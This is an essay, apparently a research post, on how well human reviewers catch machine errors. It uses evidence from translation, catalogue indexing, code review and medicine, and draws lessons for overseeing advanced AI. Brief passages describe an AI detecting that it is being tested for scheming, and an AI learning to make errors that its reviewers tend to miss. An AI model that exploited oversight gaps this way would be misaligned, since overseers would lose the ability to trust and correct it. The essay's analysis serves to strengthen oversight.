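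Reviewers catch garbled words more easily than wrong years, so the researcher's choice of errors strongly affects the result. Planted errors therefore have to resemble the machine's own mistakes. Reviewers mustn't know where the errors are, and ideally don't know that any were planted, since people tend to read more carefully when they expect a test.

Researchers also have to plant enough errors to estimate a translator's catch rate precisely. If a translator catches 6 of 13, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 19% to 75%. But planting too many makes the text unlike normal work, and the reviewer learns to expect errors. Someone also has to remove the uncaught errors before the text is published, which matters if an employer wants to plant them routinely, as employers in some other occupations do.

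### The QE4PE experiment

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used planted errors to test whether highlighting suspicious words helps professional translators correct machine translations. The study involved 42 translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the texts beforehand to provide one set of highlights, 24 took part in the main experiment, and 12 judged the results.

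The 24 translators all corrected the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. The machine translation came from NLLB, an open model from Meta. Sarti and colleagues then added the same 13 critical errors to the translations in both languages. For example, they took the "no" out of "No significant differences were found" and replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with a protein kinase. They also changed numbers, corrupted acronyms and reversed the meaning of a verb.

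A warm-up task showed how fast each translator worked. For each language, the researchers then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each of four conditions:

- No highlights.
- Highlights from human consensus, on words that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed.
- Highlights from a trained model, XCOMET-XXL, which had learned to detect errors from translations that people had marked.
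- Highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts of it switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most between runs.

### Catch rates with and without highlights

The paper's appendix gives the share of the six translators in each condition who corrected each planted error. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

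| Planted errors caught | No highlights | Human consensus | Trained model | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Four wrong acronyms | 4% | 46% | 29% | 38% |
| The other nine | 61% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| Removed negation | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Sarti and colleagues write that translators with highlights edited "16-20% more" critical errors, by which they mean percentage points. A relative increase of that size would have raised the catch rate from 44% to only 51–53%. Translators with highlights caught about 40% more planted errors than those without.

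The 44% isn't a general figure for professionals, since those in *Smarter edits* caught 62.5% of a different set of planted errors without highlights. The rate in this experiment also depends heavily on the four acronyms, three of which were in the same document. Almost nobody corrected the acronyms without highlights, and they account for more than half of the improvement. For the other nine errors, the improvement was 9 to 13 points.

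Each translator had 13 planted errors to find. The six working without highlights caught 34 of 78 (44%), and the 18 working with highlights caught 143 of 234 (61%). If every chance to catch an error were independent, luck would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But the group without highlights had only six people, and one or two careless readers among them could explain much of the difference. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

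Translators often left highlighted errors uncorrected. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still missed or ignored 40% of them. They had some reason to ignore the highlights, because most were on text they judged acceptable. They changed only 20% to 25% of the text that the uncertainty method highlighted.

The removed negation is the most worrying case, because 14 of the 24 professionals didn't restore it and delivered a medical abstract that reported significant differences where the original reported none. Highlights didn't help, although two of the three methods highlighted the passage in both languages. As with a missing subject heading, the error was something absent from the text.

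The highlights from human consensus were meant to show the best that highlighting could do, but they missed about a third of the planted errors. In Italian they covered only 5 of the 13. A word was highlighted only if at least two of the three earlier professional editors had changed it, so those editors had apparently missed many of the errors.

### What the translators thought

In a questionnaire, 3 of the 18 translators who saw highlights agreed that the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and 14 disagreed. One agreed that the highlights had influenced their editing. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

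Yet on average they caught about two more of the 13 planted errors than the translators without highlights. They may have underestimated the help because they couldn't know what they would have missed without it, and once you have seen an error it's hard to imagine overlooking it. Two extra errors in 6,800 words are also easy to forget, while every useless highlight is annoying.

So reviewers' impressions are poor evidence of their catch rate, which they could overestimate or underestimate. The same caution applies to the MEDLINE indexers' belief that the suggestions had improved their skills.

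Some research on highlighting has relied largely on participants' impressions. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues, 2021), 17 participants corrected German translations with highlights at four levels of accuracy, measured by F1 score. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated the highlights' helpfulness at 1.5 for an F1 score of 63.5%, 3.25 for 75%, 7 for 85% and 8 for 95%. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 score of at least 80% to be useful.

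They also found that better highlights led to faster work and to translations closer to a reference version. But everyone in the experiment had highlights, so it can't show whether the less accurate ones were worse than none. The highlights in QE4PE matched the translators' edits with F1 scores below 50%. That is a different measure, but it suggests that highlights can raise the catch rate well before they are accurate enough for people to find them helpful. More recently, *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reported that 12 volunteers found their work less demanding with AI highlights, but it didn't measure how many errors they missed.

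### More editing in Italian, less in Dutch

The highlights also seemed to change how much text the translators edited. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. Other professionals then counted the errors in 148 of the edited segments. The table gives the average per translator.

| | No highlights | Human consensus | Trained model | Model's uncertainty |
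|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: text changed | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Italian: major errors left | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Dutch: text changed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Dutch: major errors left | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

(The raw translations of these segments had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.)

Translators who edited more didn't reliably leave fewer errors. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights changed over twice as much text as those without highlights, but also left over twice as many major errors. Among Dutch translators, those with uncertainty highlights left the fewest major errors. Averaged over the two languages, translators left about 30 major errors with either kind of machine highlights and about 22 without highlights, even though machine highlights seemed to help with the planted errors. Translators may have spent effort on harmless highlighted words and overlooked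 ordinary mistakes elsewhere, but with three people in each group, the results could also reflect differences between individual translators.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may explain why the Italian and Dutch translators reacted differently. The Dutch result has a simpler possible explanation, because the apparent drop in editing with highlights depends on one translator. In the paper's breakdown by working speed, the three Dutch translators without highlights changed about 2%, 10% and 19% of the biomedical text, and 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media posts. Without the heaviest editor, their average falls to about 9%, which is no more than that of the groups with highlights.

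The increase in Italian is more convincing because fast, average and slow translators all changed more text with highlights, although the comparison group without highlights had only three people. At the end of the experiment, all 24 translators edited a few documents without highlights, so it should be possible to check how much each of them normally edits.

Highlights made no consistent difference to speed. Many translators worked more slowly with them on the biomedical abstracts and faster on the social media posts, perhaps because a highlighted medical term can take time to look up. Faster translators didn't produce clearly worse text than slower ones.

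### Errors that the highlights miss

An aid that directs attention to some words may draw it away from others. One planted error in QE4PE, an addition that wasn't in the original text, fits this concern. The trained model didn't highlight it in either language. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six who saw the trained model's highlights did.

A difference of three people could be chance, so it helps to look at all the errors. The trained model highlighted six of the planted errors in both languages and missed three others in both.

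| Planted errors | Caught without highlights | Caught with the trained model's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Six that the model highlighted in both languages | 61% | 78% |
| Three that the model missed in both languages | 39% | 36% |

The highlights seem to have helped translators catch the errors that the model highlighted, but made little difference to the errors it missed. So the three errors that the model missed made up a larger share of the escaped errors among translators who saw its highlights (37%) than among those who worked without them (25%). As a highlighting tool improves, a growing share of the errors left after review will be ones that both the tool and the reviewer missed.

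*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested more directly whether people overlook what an aid fails to mark. Professional translators marked errors in German translations, either from scratch or starting from GPT-4's marks. The researchers inserted nonsense into some sentences (one example ends with "squirrels are never") and made sure the AI's marks didn't cover it. Translators working alone marked the nonsense 56% of the time, and those with AI help 71%.

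This is some evidence against the concern, but other results from the same experiment are less favourable. Translators working alone scored the nonsense version below the intact one in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for those with AI help. The group with AI help also ended up with over three times as many error marks per segment, so they may just have become readier to call something an error. Nonsense is also much easier to notice than a missing "no".

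The planted nonsense also lowered the translators' trust in the AI. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. This reaction was sensible, because the AI had missed something obvious. But frequent planted errors can make reviewers more sceptical than they would be in ordinary work, so a catch rate from such a test may be too high.

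### Highlights on correct text

Riley and colleagues ran the opposite test, marking correct text as wrong. In one document for each language pair, they added false marks, each labelled as a major error, to one or two random words that none of three earlier raters had marked. Professional translators who were then asked to revise the marks left 12.8% of the false ones unchanged for Chinese into English and 24.8% for English into German.

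One English–German translator kept 78.8% of them, while the median was 13.5%. An employer who looked only at the average would see a moderate problem across the team, even though a few people who accepted almost everything caused much of it. Catch rates could be just as uneven, so it would be useful to know QE4PE's results for each translator as well as for each error.

Other kinds of help may work better than highlights, at least for people who can't check the translation themselves. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who didn't know Spanish decided whether Spanish machine translations of texts in their own language were safe to share. They decided first without help and then with one of four aids. An explanation from a language model, a translation back into their own language, and a table of questions and answers each significantly improved their decisions, but error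 highlights did not.

The highlights and the explanation also led people to over-rely on the aid more often than the other two did. Back-translation may have caused less over-reliance because readers have to compare two texts and draw their own conclusion. Even so, the participants were better at confirming good translations than at detecting bad ones. Professional translators can already read both texts, so these aids might help them less.

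### An older model and a few weeks of work

The experiments on highlighting are weak evidence about how people check very accurate machines. NLLB is now an old model, and Sarti and colleagues deliberately chose documents that were difficult for it, each with at least three suspected errors. A translator who meets a real mistake every few sentences has good reason to stay alert. With one of today's best systems, the same translator might read for an hour without finding anything serious, and nobody has tested whether highlights help then. They might keep people attentive, or they might lead people to read only the highlighted text.

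The main task in QE4PE took two weeks, which is long enough for translators to get annoyed by bad highlights but probably too short for them to come to depend on good ones. To test for that dependence, researchers would have to plant errors at intervals over a year or more and deliberately leave some without highlights.

Natural errors become scarcer as machines improve, but researchers can always plant more. To distinguish a catch rate of 44% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, a study needs about 150 chances to catch an error in each condition, roughly twice as many as QE4PE had. Thirty translators with five planted errors each would be enough. Errors would still be fairly rare in each person's work, and one unusual translator would affect the results much less.

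## Which findings carry over to the oversight of more capable AI

The translators in the planted-error experiments had the original text in front of them and could have translated it themselves. People who oversee advanced AI systems may have neither advantage, so it isn't obvious how much of the evidence from libraries and translation applies to them. The argument that it does apply has four steps:

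1. Better systems make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are harder to see.
2. Reviewers catch a smaller share of those errors.
3. People who only review lose the skill that reviewing requires.
4. So human oversight weakens as systems improve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a version of this argument about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input. They stress that the people overseeing agents lose skill and attention, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, reach a similar conclusion about safety research done by AI, but mainly because they expect its errors to be hard to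 see.

### Fewer errors that are harder to see

The evidence is strong that better systems make fewer errors. In Yamada's experiments, the newer translation engine made a third as many major errors as the older one. MEDLINE's newest indexing software mislabelled far fewer human studies than its predecessor.

The evidence is mixed on whether errors become harder to notice as machines improve. In translation, jumbled sentences gave way to fluent ones with the wrong meaning, which are harder to notice. Language models will probably cause the same change in scanned text, although the studies of volunteers predate them. MEDLINE is a counterexample, because its newest software omits far fewer headings than the previous version, and omissions were the errors that reviewers found hardest to notice. The effect of improvement therefore depends on which errors the older machine made.

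Current AI work looks more like translation. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports that a review written by a language model seemed competent at first but left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned. Only someone who knew the field would have noticed. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, but AI can now write clearly about bad research too.

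Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. In their example, an AI tests whether another AI is secretly pursuing its own goals but names the test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the other AI that it is being tested. But a strange mistake can also be easy to spot, as garbled words were, at least after reviewers have learned about it.

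### A smaller share of errors caught

There is moderate evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves. The catch rate was about ten percentage points lower in Yamada's second group of students, though that comparison is weak. Volunteer proofreaders caught a smaller share of errors on cleaner pages, and radiologists missed more cancers where cancers were rare. These results agree, but none of the studies followed the same reviewers as their machine improved. The MEDLINE and Library of Congress records contain no catch rates.

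The catch rate may also fall because there are fewer easy errors to find, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before. An employer could then give them better aids, such as the highlights that seem to have helped professional translators catch planted errors.

### Loss of skill

These cases give the least support to the claim that reviewers lose their skill, because none of the studies tested how well indexers, cataloguers or professional translators worked without the machine before and after years of reviewing its output.

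Mitchell and colleagues rely on evidence from elsewhere, citing studies of deskilling in other fields, programmers who say they struggle to stay attentive, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study measured brain connectivity while people were using the model, so it doesn't show a lasting loss.

They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work goes on, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This argument is a good reason to expect adaptation to be difficult, but it isn't evidence that skills decline.

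An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual does. Now that software indexes MEDLINE, few people have a reason to learn to index an article from scratch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly warns that if AI companies employ fewer researchers, those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who use AI from the start may never develop the skill. This seems a more immediate concern than experts forgetting what they know.

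A falling catch rate would weaken oversight even if reviewers kept their skills. If they also lost those skills, the decline would be hard to reverse, because nobody could take over if the machine proved unreliable.

### Fewer escaped errors despite a lower catch rate

If the only goal is a good catalogue, the number of errors that get past review matters more than the share people catch. In Yamada's experiments, that number fell even though people caught a smaller share, and the share could have dropped much further before the gain disappeared. At MEDLINE, the newest software without any review did better on human studies than older software with a curator. Someone with that goal should usually accept weaker review in exchange for a much better machine.

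This reply can fail when volume grows. Suppose an AI system writes three times as many changes to a company's software as its programmers used to, and reviewers catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, so 70% escape instead of 40%. The AI would have to make 81% fewer errors per change to keep the number of missed errors the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

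The reply can also fail when a single missed error would do great harm. In a hypothetical case, a person must approve an AI system's actions, a few of which would be disastrous.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that would be disastrous | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Expected number of disasters | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 2% | 39% |

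After review, each of the newer system's actions is a quarter as likely to end in disaster, but the system takes a hundred times as many actions, so the overall risk is much higher. For a library, one missed error per 200,000 records would be an excellent result.

Libraries can also learn from errors that get past their checks, because users report some of them and staff can correct the records. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers often lack this chance. If a company wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe, it may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake.

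The reply is also weak because it depends on somebody knowing how many errors escaped. Yamada could count them because an expert can mark the errors in a short text. An overseer with no answer key sees only the errors they catch, so a falling catch rate can make a system look safer than it is. This matters more to an overseer who is also trying to decide whether to trust the system than to a cataloguer, who reviews mainly to fix records.

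### How overseeing AI differs from correcting text

A post-editor can compare each sentence with the original, and a volunteer can compare each line with the page image. This is tedious, but it can settle most questions. An overseer who reads an AI system's research report has no original to compare it with. They can check the data and rerun the experiments, but they still have to judge whether those were the right experiments to run.

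Reviewers in these trades could also do the task themselves, which helps them see what is missing or doubtful. Knowing the subject helps too, as it did for researchers who corrected translations in their own field. People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found, such as a completed sudoku. For now, people could also write much of the code and text that they review, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that methods for making very capable AI safe may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. The library evidence therefore applies best to AI whose work people can still understand.

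A capable AI system could also learn to make the kinds of error its reviewers tend to miss, which the older machines did not do.

Much of the work also doesn't come in separate items. One wrong subject heading affects one record, but a safety assessment combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten AI-written papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than one paper if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. A reviewer could find no fault in any of them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

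The timing of the checks also differs. A post-editor finishes checking a translation before it is released, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times during a task. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Some differences help the overseer. A volunteer couldn't ask the OCR program why it had read a word as it did, but a programmer can ask an AI system to explain its code. The programmer can also run tests on the code and have a second system look for faults. The explanation may be wrong, but the test results are evidence that doesn't depend on it.

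### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

People at software companies now review AI output on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. By April 2026 the developers had roughly reached the target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

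| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI software | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 changes the company made before, it made about 3,100 afterwards, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to nearly 1,000. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 390 to about 650. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

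The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This also fits the reply that more errors need not get through when people check less, since the AI may have written better code and the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people missed.

But reverts are an imperfect measure of escaped errors. Like users' reports of faulty MEDLINE records, they include only errors that somebody noticed. A security flaw can stay hidden for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause one obvious failure. Developers can also fix a bug instead of undoing the change that caused it. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written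 code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady, and reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

None of this shows what share of errors reviewers catch. An approval without comment could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they didn't read it. Some evidence suggests that people take reviewing AI-written code seriously. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion, with the author, month and size of the change held constant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones,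 though they reported checking both in much the same ways.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Overall, 61% of AI-written changes received no review. This figure is much less alarming when compared with the one for human-written changes in the same projects. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

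| Reviewed by | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Counting only whether a person had commented would therefore overstate how much people were evaluating the code.

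### Experts judging AI-written research proposals

Errors are harder to define when the output is a research idea. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

Two researchers working alone preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs where a confident researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale.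 They estimate that other researchers agreed 77% of the time on these relatively clear cases. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

Low agreement limits how often the researchers can be right. Suppose each pair has a better proposal, and two equally good judges each pick it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. If they share some biases, the true figure is lower, because they agree on the wrong answer more often.

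A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time would probably have helped, since 17% of the disagreements came from misreading and another 9% from not knowing about earlier work. But careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

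Choosing a weak proposal usually wastes time and money, which is much less serious than approving a dangerous system. The study also doesn't measure how well researchers find mistakes in finished work, but it shows that experience in a field doesn't guarantee consistent judgement of AI output when there is no answer key. Two indexers choosing from thousands of subject headings agreed far more often than chance would predict.

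### Authors who may not understand their papers

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, an author can now submit a result without being able to check it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, but its public list for 2027 has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

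Authors may use AI, but they must put their names on the paper, make it public and appear on no more than five submissions. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The rules move part of the checking back to the authors. An author who has worked through a proof well enough to explain it has probably caught some of its errors, while one who only passes on the AI's text adds no review. But the talk only tests understanding, and an author can clearly explain a proof that is wrong. An author could also learn a talk that AI helped write, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, which would total nearly 700 hours for all 1,665 papers. STOC calls the rules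 an experiment, and authors won't hear which papers it has accepted until February 2027.

### Computer-checked proofs

For some work, a machine can take over the search for errors almost completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It catches close to 100% of invalid steps, however rare or plausible the errors are and however much material there is to check.

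But somebody still has to judge whether the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a list and proves that "the output is always in order". The proof would be valid even if the program always returned an empty list, because the statement omits the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. Like a missing subject heading in a catalogue record, this is an error of omission. The kernel can't catch it because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement covers everything the program is meant to do.

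Definitions can also differ from their everyday meaning. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include negatives. A reader who expects −1 could misunderstand a theorem that uses subtraction. A reviewer therefore has to check the theorem's statement, any extra assumptions, and any definitions it depends on that aren't already well established. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so reviewers can give them much more attention. Reviewers could also write the statement themselves before the AI starts work, so that the AI's version doesn't influence theirs.

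A correct proof may take people a long time to understand. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz worked with several other experts and an AI model, then gave talks explaining the proof to colleagues. People can trust a computer-checked proof without understanding it, but understanding it helps them decide what to do with the result.

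Ordinary software rarely comes with a full formal statement of what it should do, so machine checks are less certain. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), automatic tests and an AI reviewer stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific code. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, although most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses. Settling all those objections would still take a person a lot of work.

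*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar limit in small experiments with five planted bugs each. An AI reviewer found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Other bugs broke a convention that the code didn't mention, and someone who knew the trade had to supply the rule. For example, a program called for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection rates for such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the AI model.

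Using several AI reviewers may help less than using several people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 82% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, so AI is a useful addition to human review. But AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. If AI reviewers also miss the same errors, adding a second one helps less than adding a second person.

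Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is easy to verify, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about what makes a good answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what an experiment implies about an AI system's future behaviour is fuzzy. A proof checker could confirm that a program never sends files outside a company's network, once someone has defined the network and what counts as sending. But there is no agreed formal definition of "safe to deploy" for an AI system.

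## Ways to keep reviewers competent

Where no proof checker can do the job, people still have to find the errors. Second readings, highlighting and selective review can help a team catch more of them, but they don't maintain anyone's skill. Five other measures might maintain it: regular work without the machine, planted errors with feedback, pay and time allowances that don't reward skipping checks, retraining when the machine changes, and a steady supply of trained newcomers. Nobody seems to have run a test lasting years of any of these measures on people who review AI output. Most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors, airport screeners and laboratory volunteers, and only some of those studies followed the same people over time.

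### Regular work without the machine

A translation agency could have its post-editors translate some texts from scratch, and a software company could have its programmers write and review some code with the AI tools switched off. If the machine makes people s times as fast, and they spend a share u of their hours without it:

share of output lost = u × (1 − 1/s)

If the machine doubles reviewers' speed and they work without it for 10% of their hours, the employer loses 5% of output. If it makes them ten times as fast, the loss is 9%. The unaided work can also be useful in itself. MEDLINE, for example, needs articles newly indexed by people to test its software.

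The best-known evidence that people need such practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

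*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study, and there are several reasons to doubt that it shows deskilling:

- The centres became much busier. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Osmani also asks whether people with 27 years of experience could really lose a skill in three months.
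- Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had managed without it before. This is what we'd expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Deskilling could also explain it, if the doctors had stopped searching for themselves.
- About two-thirds of the fall came from five of the 19 doctors. These were the women, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The women's high starting rate may have been partly luck.
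- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so any extra misses were probably of less dangerous growths.

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

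| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The Polish figures count adenomas and cancers, so the countries' levels aren't comparable. The last two Polish columns cover the same three months.)

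After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's unaided rate had changed significantly. But the result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and if they had started to miss smaller polyps, the study would not have shown it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, in which case the effect might fade once they stop using it. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is evidence against this explanation. For three years it followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, and the detection rate without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a small loss. Together, the three studies make a rapid loss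 of skill look unlikely, but a smaller or slower one is still possible.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits seem the better place to start, since they would show whether the practice is needed.

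Budzyń and two co-authors replied with a comparison to aviation, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. The pilot study compares groups, and steering an aircraft is a physical skill that may fade faster than knowledge of a language or a programming language. The findings are still a reason to schedule regular practice rather than rely on what people learned years ago.

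People can only practise this way while they can do the task themselves. If an AI system's work is too hard for its overseers to do, they could practise on smaller problems of the same kind, but nobody knows how well that would prepare them.

### Planted errors with feedback

Airports have planted false threats for many years. While a security officer looks at the X-ray of a passenger's bag, software sometimes adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this usually happens to 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the false image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. EU rules require more training for officers who score below a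 threshold.

A software company could do something similar by changing a limit or deleting a necessary check in AI-written code. It would tell the reviewer about the error as soon as they had decided, and restore the code before anyone used it. The reviewer should then check the code again, as airport officers do with a bag, because it may also contain a real error.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. Over that time, the share that officers detected rose to around 90%. We can't tell whether the false threats caused this, because there was no comparison group without them. The officers may have improved through training or experience, or the airport may have hired better people. Officers may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

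Officers who did better on the false threats also caught more real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and officers caught 79% of them. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the false threats would be expected to catch about 85%. But officers caught a smaller share of the real items than of the false threats, so an employer shouldn't treat a planted-error score as the catch rate for real errors.

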